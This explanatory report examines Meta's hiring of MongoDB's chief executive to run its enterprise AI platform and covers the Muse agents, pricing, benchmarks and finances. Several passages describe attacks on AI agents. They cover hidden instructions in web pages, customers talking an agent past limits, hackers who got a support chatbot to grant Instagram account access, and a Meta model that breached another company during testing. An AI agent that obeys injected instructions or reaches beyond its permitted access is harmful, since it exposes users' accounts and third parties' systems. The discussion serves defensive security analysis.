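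The results are evidence against the fear that Desai left because he saw trouble ahead. MongoDB raised its revenue forecast for the year from between $2.99 billion and $3.03 billion to between $3.055 billion and $3.06 billion, and attributed the increase to Atlas. EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026) reports an operating profit of $34.1 million, compared with a loss of $18.4 million a year earlier. Desai's exit may have increased that profit slightly, because if he gave up shares he had not yet earned, MongoDB would have reversed the expense it had already recorded for them.

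The shares still fell 12% before the market opened on 2 December, and Wheatley (2026), in *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate*, blamed slower growth. The forecast for the next quarter probably contributed. MongoDB expects revenue of $814 million to $819 million, only 17% or 18% more than a year earlier. Pawar (2026), in *MongoDB Q3 Fiscal 2027 Earnings*, reports that it expects Atlas's growth to slow to about 26%. The comparison is hard because a large deal swelled EA revenue in the same quarter of the previous year. Companies also like to set forecasts they can beat, as MongoDB had just done.

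MongoDB's shares fell 12% in December even though the company had beaten expectations for the quarter, so the 18% or 19% fall in September, when it lost its chief executive, is less extraordinary than it would be for a slower-growing company.

If Desai's departure does lasting harm, it will probably take longer to appear. Senior people he recruited might leave, or a new chief executive might change the product plans and lose months doing so. Large customers might delay long contracts until they know who is in charge. Five weeks under Ittycheria were too short for most of these effects to show in MongoDB's financial results.

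### Meta's shares fell too

Meta's shares also fell on 28 September. BFM Bourse reported them down 3% at $726 at the open, while BriefTea's *Meta hires MongoDB CEO to lead new business platform*, summarising a CNBC report, puts the fall at about 5%. The shares had risen 11% the week before, which Dina attributes to excitement about Muse. Even after a 5% fall, they would be about 5% above where they started that week.

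No executive's appointment could plausibly account for the whole 5% fall in Meta's shares. Meta has roughly 2.5 billion shares, so the fall removed more than $90 billion from its value, nearly three times what all of MongoDB was worth before Desai resigned. Some investors were probably selling after the previous week's rise, and others may have disliked the prospect of another expensive venture. Meta also announced the hire and the new business together, so it is impossible to tell from the share price how much investors were reacting to Desai rather than to the plan.

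MongoDB's share price is a poor guide to how Desai will do at Meta, because it reflects what investors think MongoDB is worth without him. They could mark the shares down heavily because the board had no successor ready, even if they expected him to fail at Meta.

Even if Desai's business does well, Meta's share price will remain a poor measure of it. Eventually adding 2% to Meta's value, about $37 billion at the price before the announcement, would be a major success for Desai. Meta's shares moved by more than 4% in a single day.

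## Meta's earlier attempts to sell to businesses

Meta's history is a better guide to how Desai might do than MongoDB's share price. Hwang wrote for the Korean news site DigitalToday in 2026 that Meta has spent more than ten years trying to sell to businesses, with limited results. Its main attempts were an office communication product, a business AI unit, a search for ways to make money from its Llama models, and a team of engineers for large customers.

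### Workplace

In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, launched Workplace, a version of Facebook for use inside companies. Employees had a news feed, groups and chat, and employers paid a monthly fee per employee. The main competitors were Slack and Microsoft Teams. Julien Codorniou, a Facebook vice president, ran Workplace for most of its first five years.

Facebook said in May 2021 that Workplace had 7 million paid subscribers. At the standard price of $4 a month, they would have brought in about $340 million a year before discounts, less than 0.3% of Facebook's 2021 revenue of $118 billion.

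PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* says that customers had concerns about data security and that Workplace didn't connect properly with the other software companies used. Poor integration is a serious problem for an office product because employees who keep documents and customer records elsewhere have to keep switching between programs. Microsoft also included Teams in Office subscriptions that many companies already had, so Workplace was an extra cost for them.

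Meta announced in May 2024 that it would close Workplace to focus on AI, and it wound the service down in stages over the next two years, which is probably why Hwang dates the end to 2024 and PYMNTS to 2026. The closure may make Desai's job a little harder, because companies had to move their internal messages off Workplace, and some of the people who managed those moves will now be deciding whether to buy from Meta again.

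### Clara Shih's Business AI unit

In November 2024 Meta hired Clara Shih to lead a new group called Business AI. She came from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records and sales, where she had been chief executive of the AI division. Earlier she had founded Hearsay Systems, which made social media tools for sales teams. According to Verdict, she wrote on LinkedIn that the group's aim was "to make cutting-edge AI accessible to every business".

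It was unclear what the group would sell. The Decoder's *Meta launches business AI division under former Salesforce AI CEO Clara Shih* said at the time that Meta might compete directly with Microsoft and OpenAI, or only add AI to its existing products, such as its advertising tools. The group was also going to work on AI for Meta's virtual and augmented reality hardware.

Shih staffed the group largely with Meta veterans. According to The Information's *Meta's Open-Source AI Prepares to Go to Market*, published in early 2025, her direct reports had worked on business messaging, Workplace and Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell things. Her team therefore had some experience of selling to companies, though part of it came from Workplace, which Meta was already closing.

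She left after a year. Bloomberg's *Meta's Chief Revenue Officer Exits in Broad Leadership Reshuffle* (2025) reports that she decided to step back after her father died unexpectedly. Her departure is therefore weak evidence of how the unit was doing. John Hegeman, the chief revenue officer, left at the same time to start a company. Reuters' *Meta's chief revenue officer John Hegeman leaves to launch startup* reports that he announced in a Facebook post that Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, would take over Business AI.

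Some work in this area continued after Shih left. Meta launched Meta Business Agent worldwide in June 2026 after testing the technology for close to two years, according to *Meta Launches AI Business Agent Inside WhatsApp to Take on Enterprise Rivals* (Carey, 2026). The first tests, in India, Mexico and a few other markets, must have begun at about the time Shih joined or a few months earlier. Two years is a long time in AI, but the worldwide launch makes the agent hard to call a failure, and it is now one of the four products that Desai has to sell.

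### Looking for a way to sell Llama

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released for anyone to download. A company with suitable chips could run Llama on its own computers, usually without paying Meta anything. A company without them could pay a cloud provider to run it. The Decoder gives Shih's figure of more than 600 million downloads by November 2024, which is evidence of wide interest, but a download brought Meta no revenue.

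At first Zuckerberg left most of the selling of Llama 3 to other technology companies, with "mixed results so far", according to The Information's *Meta's Search for AI Clout Takes It Into New Terrain*. In December 2024 Justin Osofsky, a longtime Meta executive, became head of partnerships and business development and was to lead work on a "go-to-market strategy" for Llama (whom to sell to, how to reach them and what to charge for), according to Axios' *Meta restructures biz leadership, names new CRO*. He reported to Olivan, the chief operating officer.

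Osofsky had run Meta's sales to small and medium-sized businesses and its content partnerships, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adjusts Leadership Structure as Chief Business Officer Steps Down*. That experience was useful for making deals, but it didn't include selling AI models to a bank. Llama was also only one part of his broad job.

In November 2024 Meta began to allow US military uses of its models. Soon afterwards, The Information reported, it advertised for a director to build a team that would get federal, state and local agencies to use its AI. Meta also advertised jobs helping government contractors and large companies use the models.

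It is unclear how much money this made or when Osofsky's assignment ended. By September 2026 Meta was charging for its models through the Muse API, so it could earn money from a popular model without selling something else alongside it.

### Naomi Gleit's Enterprise Solutions unit

Gleit was one of Meta's first employees and a founding member of its user growth team. She took over Business AI in November 2025. Six months later, as part of a company-wide restructuring, Meta created a unit under her called Enterprise Solutions. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) describes an 18 May memo that moved 7,000 employees into several new groups working on AI products. PYMNTS names Enterprise Solutions as one of the new initiatives, but doesn't say how many of the 7,000 joined it.

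The Information's *Internal Memo Reveals Meta's Plan to Kickstart Its Enterprise AI Business* (2026) made the plan public on 27 May. Gleit had written to staff that Meta would place engineers and product managers inside large corporate customers. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Embedding Engineers With Customers to Push AI Adoption*, the teams consist of product managers to lead the work with each customer, data engineers to prepare the customer's data for Meta's AI, and software engineers to connect Meta's tools to the customer's systems.

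Suppose a retailer wants an agent that handles returns. The product manager would agree with the retailer which returns the agent may approve by itself and which ones a person must check. The data engineers would find the order records, which may be spread over several old databases, and put them in a form the agent can use. The software engineers would connect the agent to the payment system so it can issue refunds, and test what happens when a customer lies about a purchase.

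The industry calls these people forward-deployed engineers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built its business over two decades by sending engineers to work at its customers' offices. Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026) describes their purpose as writing custom code and navigating a customer's internal politics over AI. Settling internal disagreements can take longer than writing the code. The retailer's finance department may not want an agent issuing refunds at all, and an engineer on site can find out why and suggest a limit the department will accept.

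Other companies had started this work before Meta. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had already set up a subsidiary for it with more than $4 billion in initial investment, that Anthropic had formed a similar venture with Wall Street firms, and that Salesforce had committed to 1,000 forward-deployed engineers. Google Cloud was also building a team. Meta had no results of its own to cite, and in the memo Gleit justified the plan by citing "great success across the industry".

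She also wrote that the unit would build "repeatable playbooks and tooling". Whether the unit made money would depend largely on these. If a team of five costs $300,000 a person each year and spends six months with its first retailer, the work costs $750,000. If the team can reuse the refund connection, the tests and the list of questions, it might finish with the next retailer in two months, for $250,000. Without such reuse, the unit would operate like a consulting firm, with costs rising about as fast as sales.

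PYMNTS called the phrase standard language for a company with a service model "it hasn't yet tested". Meta did start recruiting for the work. Its job advertisement *Practice Development Manager, Enterprise Sales Enablement & Customer Success* sought someone to turn early custom projects into "repeatable, scalable delivery frameworks" for large companies and to manage an outside consultancy that was helping Meta design the process.

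In June, Gleit told Reuters that Meta Business Agent was "definitely an enterprise play". Enterprise Solutions was then focused on that kind of agent, though it was also working on products for companies' internal tasks. Gleit said the request she heard most, especially from small businesses, was for one place to do everything. Enterprise Solutions could do little for small businesses because Meta can't afford to send engineers to each one. Gleit was trying to help them by combining Meta's separate agents for advertising, user support and internal work.

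That week Gleit also had to answer questions about hackers who had gotten Meta's AI support chatbot to give them access to high-profile Instagram accounts. Gleit said the fault was in a separate technical check and the chatbot had only exposed it. That may well be right, but a bank's security staff would want to know why Meta had given the chatbot that kind of access before testing the check.

Enterprise Solutions was about four months old when Meta announced Desai's appointment, and it is unclear what became of it. Neither Dina nor Estrada mentions the unit in connection with the new business. Meta Business Agent, which the unit was set up to deploy, is now part of Meta Enterprise Platform, so the unit has probably moved under Desai or works closely with his staff. Meta's undated biography of Gleit still lists her as in charge of "new revenue bets", but doesn't specify whether those include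 enterprise sales or whom she reports to.

The Information's *Meta Plans Sales Team, Consulting Partnerships to Win Over Big Companies* reports that Meta has since begun forming a sales organisation for small and midsize businesses. It is also building relationships with consulting firms and systems integrators, which install software for large organisations and connect it to their existing systems. If those firms do most of the installation, Meta will need fewer engineers of its own on site. Desai may have introduced this approach, but the job advertisement already involved an outside consultancy, so Gleit's team may have been moving towards it before him.

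### How Desai's job differs from Shih's

Shih is the closest precedent for Desai. Both came from senior jobs in enterprise software to run a new Meta business selling AI to companies.

| | Shih, November 2024 | Desai, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous job | Chief executive of Salesforce's AI division | Chief executive of MongoDB |
| Title at Meta | Vice President of Business AI | Chief Enterprise Platform Officer |
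| Reporting line | Probably to Hegeman | To Zuckerberg |
| Products available | Llama, business messaging, an agent in limited tests | Muse, Meta Business Agent, Muse API, Muse Code |
| Scope | AI tools for businesses of any size | Meta's full technology stack, for businesses and developers |

Shih's title comes from a Milken Institute biography, according to which she led both the development of the business AI products and the effort to make money from them. The evidence that Shih reported to Hegeman is indirect. He was head of monetisation when she was hired and spoke for Meta about her group, and he named her successor when they both left. As chief revenue officer, he reported to Olivan. If Shih reported to him, there were two people between her and Zuckerberg, whereas Desai reports to Zuckerberg directly.

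The difference in scope probably matters more. A month after Shih arrived, Meta gave Osofsky the commercial strategy for Llama, so she worked on AI tools for businesses while he worked out how to sell the model. Desai oversees both the agents and the API. He can offer a customer both in one contract, or charge little for one to sell more of the other, provided he controls the prices.

Desai also has more to sell than Shih did. In late 2024, companies could already download Llama for free, and Meta's business agent wasn't ready for a worldwide launch. Shih would have had trouble bringing in much revenue in a year, however good she was.

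Meta's sales pitch still relies partly on how many companies already use its apps. Shih pointed out in 2024 that 200 million did so every month, and Desai made much the same point when he joined. Having those companies as users must help, but Meta has had them for years without building a large software business.

### Do the earlier attempts predict another failure?

PYMNTS makes the clearest case against Meta. It argues that the gap between Meta and its competitors in enterprise AI is mainly "institutional" and that Meta has little to show for its earlier efforts. Workplace supports this argument, because Meta closed it when the company's priorities changed, even though it had millions of paying users. Since Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, it will always be tempted to move good engineers away from a small software business.

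Workplace is the only one of the four efforts that Meta clearly tried for years and then abandoned, so the other three are weaker evidence. Shih left for family reasons, and Meta went on to launch a business agent. The outcome of Osofsky's work is unclear, and Enterprise Solutions was only a few months old when Meta hired Desai. Lists of Meta's failures also tend to leave out paid messaging on WhatsApp, which businesses do buy.

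Even four clear failures wouldn't prove much. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, all four would fail about 24% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Four failures would be a reason to doubt that Meta is good at this, but we couldn't tell whether its prospects were poor or whether they were moderate and it had some bad luck. One clear failure is much weaker evidence. The attempts also shared staff and leaders, so together they are weaker evidence than four unrelated cases would be.

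Meta says its products are better now. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in October that it has "increasingly competitive models" to offer small businesses and enterprises. She has also pointed out how young some of the leading companies are, which is a good argument that a supplier doesn't need decades of enterprise experience. OpenAI and Anthropic had little when they started selling to companies, and customers came because they wanted the models.

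Meta can take that route only if customers want its models as much. "Increasingly competitive" is a modest claim, and Estrada lists third-party AI token costs among the reasons Meta's expenses rose that quarter, so Meta was paying to use other companies' AI. Its rivals also have strong models, and Carey notes that they have deep relationships with large companies and established ways of selling software to them.

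Better models also wouldn't have fixed Workplace's problems. Meta has made some progress on connecting to other software. The platform it launched in June works with hundreds of outside systems, including Shopify and Zendesk. Data security is harder to judge, and the Instagram incident won't have helped.

The most useful lesson from Workplace is that Meta may lose interest in a growing business that is still small by its standards. If Desai built a business as large as Workplace was in 2021, its revenue of about $340 million a year would be only about 0.13% of Meta's total at the current rate. Zuckerberg would then have to decide whether to keep paying for it.

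## The products Desai has to sell

Desai has four products for very different customers, whereas Workplace was one product for one kind of buyer. An office worker could use the Muse agent, a shop could put Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp, and developers could build on the Muse API or write programs with Muse Code. The agents run on Meta's language models, mainly the Muse Spark family.

### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September as a personal agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp (Meta, 2026). It can open a browser, fill out forms, send email and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

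Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that is separate from everyone else's. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta divides this machine into two parts. The agent works in one part, where it reads emails and web pages that may contain hidden instructions from attackers, and the user's passwords are in the other. A program called Sentinel checks whatever the agent tries to send to the internet and adds the real password only as the request leaves, so the agent never sees it. Muse also asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

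Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, expects Muse to make mistakes and come under attack, so it is designed to limit the damage. That is sensible, because nobody has a reliable way to make a language model ignore every malicious instruction.

Muse can already do some office work. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a test in which Muse used seven plain-English prompts to build an app for tracking sales deals, with a data table and checks for invalid entries. A small sales team could use an app like that and would otherwise need a programmer or another subscription. In another test, Muse added a row to a live Google spreadsheet in nine seconds. Both tests took place outside a company's systems, so they don't show how its security controls would respond.

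Muse is mostly free. SiliconANGLE puts the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week. Tokens are the pieces of text, about four characters each, that a model reads and writes. An agent can use tokens quickly because it often rereads its earlier work at every step. A 50-step task that rereads 100,000 tokens at each step would use 5 million, so the allowance would cover 20 such tasks a week. Heavier users can pay for a $100 plan. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as expecting most people to manage with the free version.

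Columbus cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, that consumers downloaded Muse 2.5 million times in its first 13 days. This doesn't measure demand from companies. Anyone can download a free app and never open it, but a company has to review the product, connect it to its systems and pay for it. The downloads could still help Desai, because employees who like a product at home sometimes ask for it at work. Dropbox, the file-storage service, got into many companies that way.

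### Meta Business Agent

Muse assists the person using it, while Meta Business Agent talks to a company's customers. According to Deutscher, the business agent answers common product questions, recommends things to buy and solves some technical problems. Meta also wants it to handle transactions, and TechCentral quotes Naomi Gleit saying that it should be able to "complete the payment, to process the booking, to place the order".

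A small business can set up the basic agent in minutes, according to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026). Larger companies can build custom agents and connect them to their own systems with the Meta Business Agent Platform, which Meta launched alongside the basic agent in June. A retailer might connect an agent to its Shopify store to look up orders and to Zendesk to open support cases. Reuters reports that the platform also lets larger businesses control what the agents do and measure how well they work.

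Meta offered the basic agent for free at first and planned to add paid subscriptions within months. It charges for the platform based on usage, according to *Meta Launches Global AI Business Agent with 1M Pilots and Enterprise Pricing*. The free agent could make money for Meta even without subscriptions. If it turns more WhatsApp conversations into sales, businesses have a reason to buy more messages and more ads that lead to those conversations.

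Capital Brief's *Meta unveils business AI agent* reported in June that more than a million businesses were using the agent on WhatsApp and Messenger. *Meta Launches Global AI Business Agent* describes these as installs during trials in India, Mexico and Brazil, so some businesses may have switched the agent on and ignored it. A million is only about 0.5% of the 200 million businesses that Clara Shih said were using Meta's apps each month in 2024. Even so, this is much better evidence of business demand than Muse's downloads, because all of these users are businesses.

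CIO's *Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026) reports that experts think Meta has to prove it is different in a market crowded with Salesforce, Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow, Desai's former employer. Meta's clearest advantage is owning WhatsApp. That should matter more in India or Brazil, where people routinely use WhatsApp to message shops, than in the US.

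### How an agent would handle a return

Suppose a customer messages a clothing shop on WhatsApp to return a jacket. This example is invented, but an agent handling a real return would need to take similar steps.

1. The agent reads the message, works out that the customer wants to return something and asks for the order number.
2. The shop's system emails a code to the address on the order and releases nothing until the customer enters it. A phone number alone isn't enough, because people share phones and thieves steal them.
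3. The agent requests the order from the shop's order system. Its access covers this customer's orders and nobody else's. It learns that the jacket cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago.
4. Ordinary software compares the 12 days with the shop's 30-day limit. A language model could do this too, but a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.
5. The agent asks the order system to open a return and create a postage label. The shop allows it to do this alone for items under $100. Above that, a member of staff has to approve.
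6. The agent sends the customer the label and explains when to expect the money. After the warehouse scans the jacket, the payment system refunds the original card.

At each step the system records what the customer asked, what information the agent read, which rule applied and who approved the result. If the customer disputes the refund six months later, the shop can look up what happened. The shop can also use the records to notice when someone has returned 40 jackets.

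The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends several of these safeguards for agents in general, including least-privilege access (giving a program only the access it needs), monitoring for unusual behaviour, and keeping audit logs where appropriate.

How well the limits work depends on where the shop puts them. Suppose the customer writes that a manager has already approved an $800 refund, which a language model might believe. If the payment system can never refund more than the customer paid, it will block any excess even if the agent approves it. If the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, a persuasive customer may persuade the agent to ignore it.

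The hackers who got into Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot in June seem to have exploited a failure around step 2. Reuters quotes Gleit as saying, "It wasn't the agent." She says a separate check had a bug, which people discovered because they were using the agent. This is a fair engineering distinction, but a shop's customers would lose their accounts either way.

Much of the work in this example happens outside the language model. A shop that uses Shopify can probably rely on Meta's existing connection, but a large retailer with a 20-year-old order system would need someone to build one. This is why Meta planned to place engineers with big customers.

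### Muse API and Muse Code

The Muse API, which Meta's developer site calls the Meta Model API, lets companies put Meta's models inside their own products. A company's software sends text, images or video to a model and gets an answer back.

Meta charges by use. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives a price of $4 per million input tokens for Muse Wonder, a model that Meta released on 12 October. If the conversation about the jacket took five calls to that model, with 4,000 input tokens each, the input would cost 8 cents. At that rate, a retailer with 100,000 returns a year would pay $8,000 a year for input, plus a charge for output. On its developer site, Meta also sells image generation at 1 cent an image and speech transcription at 18 cents an hour.

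Meta's API is easy to adopt. Developers can take software they wrote for OpenAI's API and point it at Meta's, and Meta promises a first working request in under five minutes. They can also reach Muse Spark through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. But customers can switch to a cheaper rival just as easily, so Meta would have to keep its models good and its prices low to hold on to the revenue.

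In late September the developer site still described access to Muse Spark as a public preview. Large companies tend to be wary of previews because suppliers can change them at short notice and often promise little about reliability.

Muse Code is for programmers. They type a request into a terminal, a window for text commands, and several agents share the work. If the clothing shop wanted to let customers start a return on its website, one agent could write the web page, another could change the order system and a third could write tests. Each agent works in its own copy of the code so they don't overwrite each other's changes. The copies then have to be merged.

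Deutscher reports that splitting tasks this way makes the work significantly faster. It should help most when the parts are independent. If the web page depends on details of the order system that another agent hasn't settled yet, the agent building the page has to wait or guess, and someone may have to fix the result.

Muse Code can also work on one problem for a long time. CDO Magazine describes a Meta test in which an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.2, used software tools more than 1,000 times over up to 24 hours. The task was to speed up kernels, small programs that do much of the calculation on AI chips. The agent could measure the speed after every change and keep whatever helped. A lot of business software has no such measure, so people have to decide whether the result is what they wanted.

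Meta sells Muse Code by subscription. It launched the product in August and by 22 September had taken it out of beta with new plans and features.

Less is known about how many people use it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, refers to "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and the API, but Muse Code had then been out for about a month at most.

### How Meta's models compare

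Meta's models have improved quickly and are competitive with those of its main rivals, but are probably not the best available. The table gives some of their results.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Test | Meta's result | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Text Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them | 1,490 | Claude Fable 5: 1,505; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,486 |
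| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | MCP Atlas, tasks that need several software tools | 88.1% | Claude Fable 5: 83.3% |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | AutomationBench, office-type work | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |

The July results come from *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The Text Arena scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. A 15-point gap means people would prefer Claude Fable 5's answer about 52% of the time, a difference few customers would notice. Muse Spark 1.1 was also cheap, at about $1.40 per task in a set of programming tests, but it took longer than other models.

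According to Deutscher, Muse Spark 1.3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five coding benchmarks, and it used about 25% fewer tokens on coding tasks than its predecessor. A customer who pays by the token would pay about a quarter less for those tasks if the price per token stayed the same.

Muse Wonder Full did well in October, tying with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its rivals have since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October. On 17 November, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Muse Wonder Full was already behind Claude Opus 5.5, so it is probably fifth or lower now, unless Meta has improved it.

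Companies that build on the API may not get Muse Wonder Full, the model that scored 56. Chen reports that Meta offers it only to Muse Code subscribers and sells the ordinary Muse Wonder through the API. A retailer therefore could not have used Muse Wonder Full for its returns agent in October.

A fifth-place model may be good enough for a returns agent, which mostly has to understand short messages and use the order system correctly. The shop will care more about price, reliability and whether the connection to its systems works. Programming is more demanding. A better model can finish jobs that a slightly worse one can't, and developers compare the two every day, so Muse Code probably depends more on Meta catching up with the leaders.

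### What large buyers ask for

A large company usually wants more from a supplier than a good model. Meta's offering is clearer for some of these requirements than for others.

| Requirement | What the buyer wants | What Meta offers |
|---|---|---|
| Data separation | The supplier keeps its data apart from other customers' and doesn't reuse it | A separate virtual machine for each Muse user; no sharing with Meta's ad systems; users can opt out of AI training |
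| Audit records | Its security staff can see what every agent did | A full history for each Muse user, but in September no apparent way for an employer to collect it |
| Administration | Its IT staff can add users, remove them and limit what they do | Controls for larger businesses on the Business Agent Platform; no apparent IT console for Muse in September |
| Support | Someone answers when the system fails | Few details at the launch |
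| Guaranteed service | The supplier pays if the service is down for too long | Few details at the launch |

Meta lets Muse users opt out of having it train its models on their interactions, which suggests that it does so by default. This is a problem if the same rule applies to business customers, because a company with 10,000 employees can't rely on each of them to change a setting. It will want a contract that forbids training on its data, and Meta may well offer one, since business customers commonly ask AI companies for this.

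The gaps in records and administration are easier to see. Columbus looked for three things that a security team would expect: an export of Muse's records to the company's monitoring system, a console for IT staff, and a connection to the software that stops confidential data from leaving. None appeared in Meta's launch documentation or in the consumer product that VentureBeat tested. Meta announced the enterprise business six days later and may have built some of them since.

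In the meantime, employees can connect Muse to their work accounts themselves. Many companies monitor the standard permission screens through which staff link one service to another. Columbus points out that an employee can instead give Muse an API key, a password for software. Controls that cover only those permissions won't detect this. The company might not know the connection exists, and its IT staff would have trouble closing it when the employee leaves.

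Meta has built administrative features like these before. Facebook's old help pages for Workplace described detailed permissions for different users, single sign-on (one company login for every service) and logs for administrators. Adding the missing features is therefore ordinary engineering work for Meta, and Desai has spent much of his career on products that need them.

Guaranteed service could take longer. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability can be down for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. To keep that promise, it needs spare capacity and staff on call at night, and it has to avoid breaking customers' software when it updates a model.

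Companies that don't want to send their data to Meta can download Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, and run it on their own machines. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Even with each parameter compressed to four bits, the model takes up about 408 gigabytes. Meta advertises that it runs on a high-end Apple desktop, the M5 Ultra Mac Studio. A bank could keep all its data on its own premises, but Meta would have the same problem making money from the downloads as it had with Llama.

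### Muse Confidential VM

Meta's most ambitious answer to the privacy problem is the planned Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. In the version of Muse that Meta launched, the company's rules and software keep each user's data separate, but Meta still runs the machines.

According to WIRED, each machine would run in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer where the processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the people who run the data centre can't read it. Users would keep the keys on their own devices. Meta is working on the system with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal.

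Customers still need to know that the machine is running the software Meta described, because a secretly altered version could copy their data. Meta plans to let selected security firms inspect the source code regularly, and it will publish the binaries, the programs that the machines run. In systems of this kind, the processor can usually produce a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The user's device can then compare this with the published program's fingerprint before releasing the key. The planned "continuous audit" would presumably extend these checks to each update.

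If this works, it would be much stronger than a promise in a contract. A company would have to trust only the processor's maker, the auditors and the design, not Meta's employees.

Sheasha writes that the current version of Muse sends limited data out of the virtual machine for Meta's models to process. A business customer's security staff would still want to know how Confidential VM protects that data on its way to the models and while they process it.

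Another difficulty is who holds the encryption keys. A consumer wants to be the only person with access, but an employer needs to get at its records when an employee leaves or a court asks for them, so Meta would probably have to let the company hold the keys. Encryption also wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong customer, so the company would still need approvals and limits like those in the jacket example.

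### Reasons to doubt Meta, and its reply

Muse had security problems in its first month. Columbus reports that a flaw in the Mac app allowed malicious software already on a user's computer to take control of the agent. Meta fixed it within a day and pointed out that a remote attacker would first have to get onto the computer. The flaw did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports a more serious flaw, which could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases.

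Most large software products have flaws, and quick repairs are a good sign. The flaw Koebler reports is still worrying for companies, because Meta's argument for Muse depends on keeping each virtual machine isolated.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that a Meta model breached another company during testing after a contractor gave it internet access. Wang told Axios that Meta, unlike other leading labs, had not needed to pause any work over safety, but had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and alignment. A cautious buyer could take the lack of a pause as reassuring or as a sign that Meta is less careful than its rivals.

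People may also be able to see some of what users ask for. Dina mentions a Reuters report that Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse, presumably to make phone calls the agent can't. A company would need to know who the callers work for and what they can read.

A retailer might also worry that Meta could learn from the retailer's customer conversations which products are selling, and use this to sell ads to the retailer's competitors. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data in a user's virtual machine with its ad systems. That would address the worry if Meta made the same promise for its business products and let someone check it. The worry is harder to address for Meta Business Agent, because the conversations take place on a messaging service that Meta owns and that earns money from businesses.

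Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* cites more than $8 billion of spending on privacy since 2019 and over 3,000 people who focus mainly on it. These figures measure effort, and a security team would learn more from an independent audit. The bug bounty is better evidence because it gives skilled people a good reason to look for flaws and tell Meta about them. Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting problems in Muse, including up to $130,000 for hidden instructions that mislead one user's agent.

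### Releases and customers since September

Meta has released new products quickly since it hired Desai. It announced Muse offerings for small and medium-sized businesses on 1 October, the two Muse Wonder models on 12 October and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Desai can't have had much to do with the models, which Meta must have started training well before it hired him.

Reports of the launch named no customers, and Meta's main announcements in October were about models. It's hard to find a large company that has publicly described using Muse across its workforce. This is not surprising after ten weeks, because large companies buy software slowly and some customers don't let suppliers name them.

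In a July report for large companies, Meta (2026) wrote that 75% of business leaders had adopted AI agents but only 15% were seeing returns. Meta used those figures to argue that companies need a better platform. Many buyers therefore seem to have already paid for agents that disappointed them, and Desai's salespeople will probably have to show them results from a similar company before they sign again.

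## What Meta's accounts and investor calls show

Meta publishes its infrastructure spending, which grew much faster than its revenue in 2026, but not a separate figure for enterprise sales. Its executives discussed the enterprise plan with investors two months before announcing Desai's appointment and again three weeks after.

### Revenue and spending

In the quarter ended 30 September, Meta's revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, but its expenses rose 68% to $51.6 billion, so operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that the expenses included a $9.9 billion charge for an August settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, expenses would have risen 36%, and operating profit would have risen 11% to about $22.9 billion.

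The effect of the AI spending is clearer in Meta's cash flow. When Meta builds a data centre, it pays straight away but deducts the cost from profit over several years. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, therefore falls well before profit does.

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $51.2 billion | $20.5 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
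| April to June 2026 | $60.8 billion | $18.8 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $64.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The settlement probably had little to do with the negative figure, because Meta will pay the states over the next decade (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

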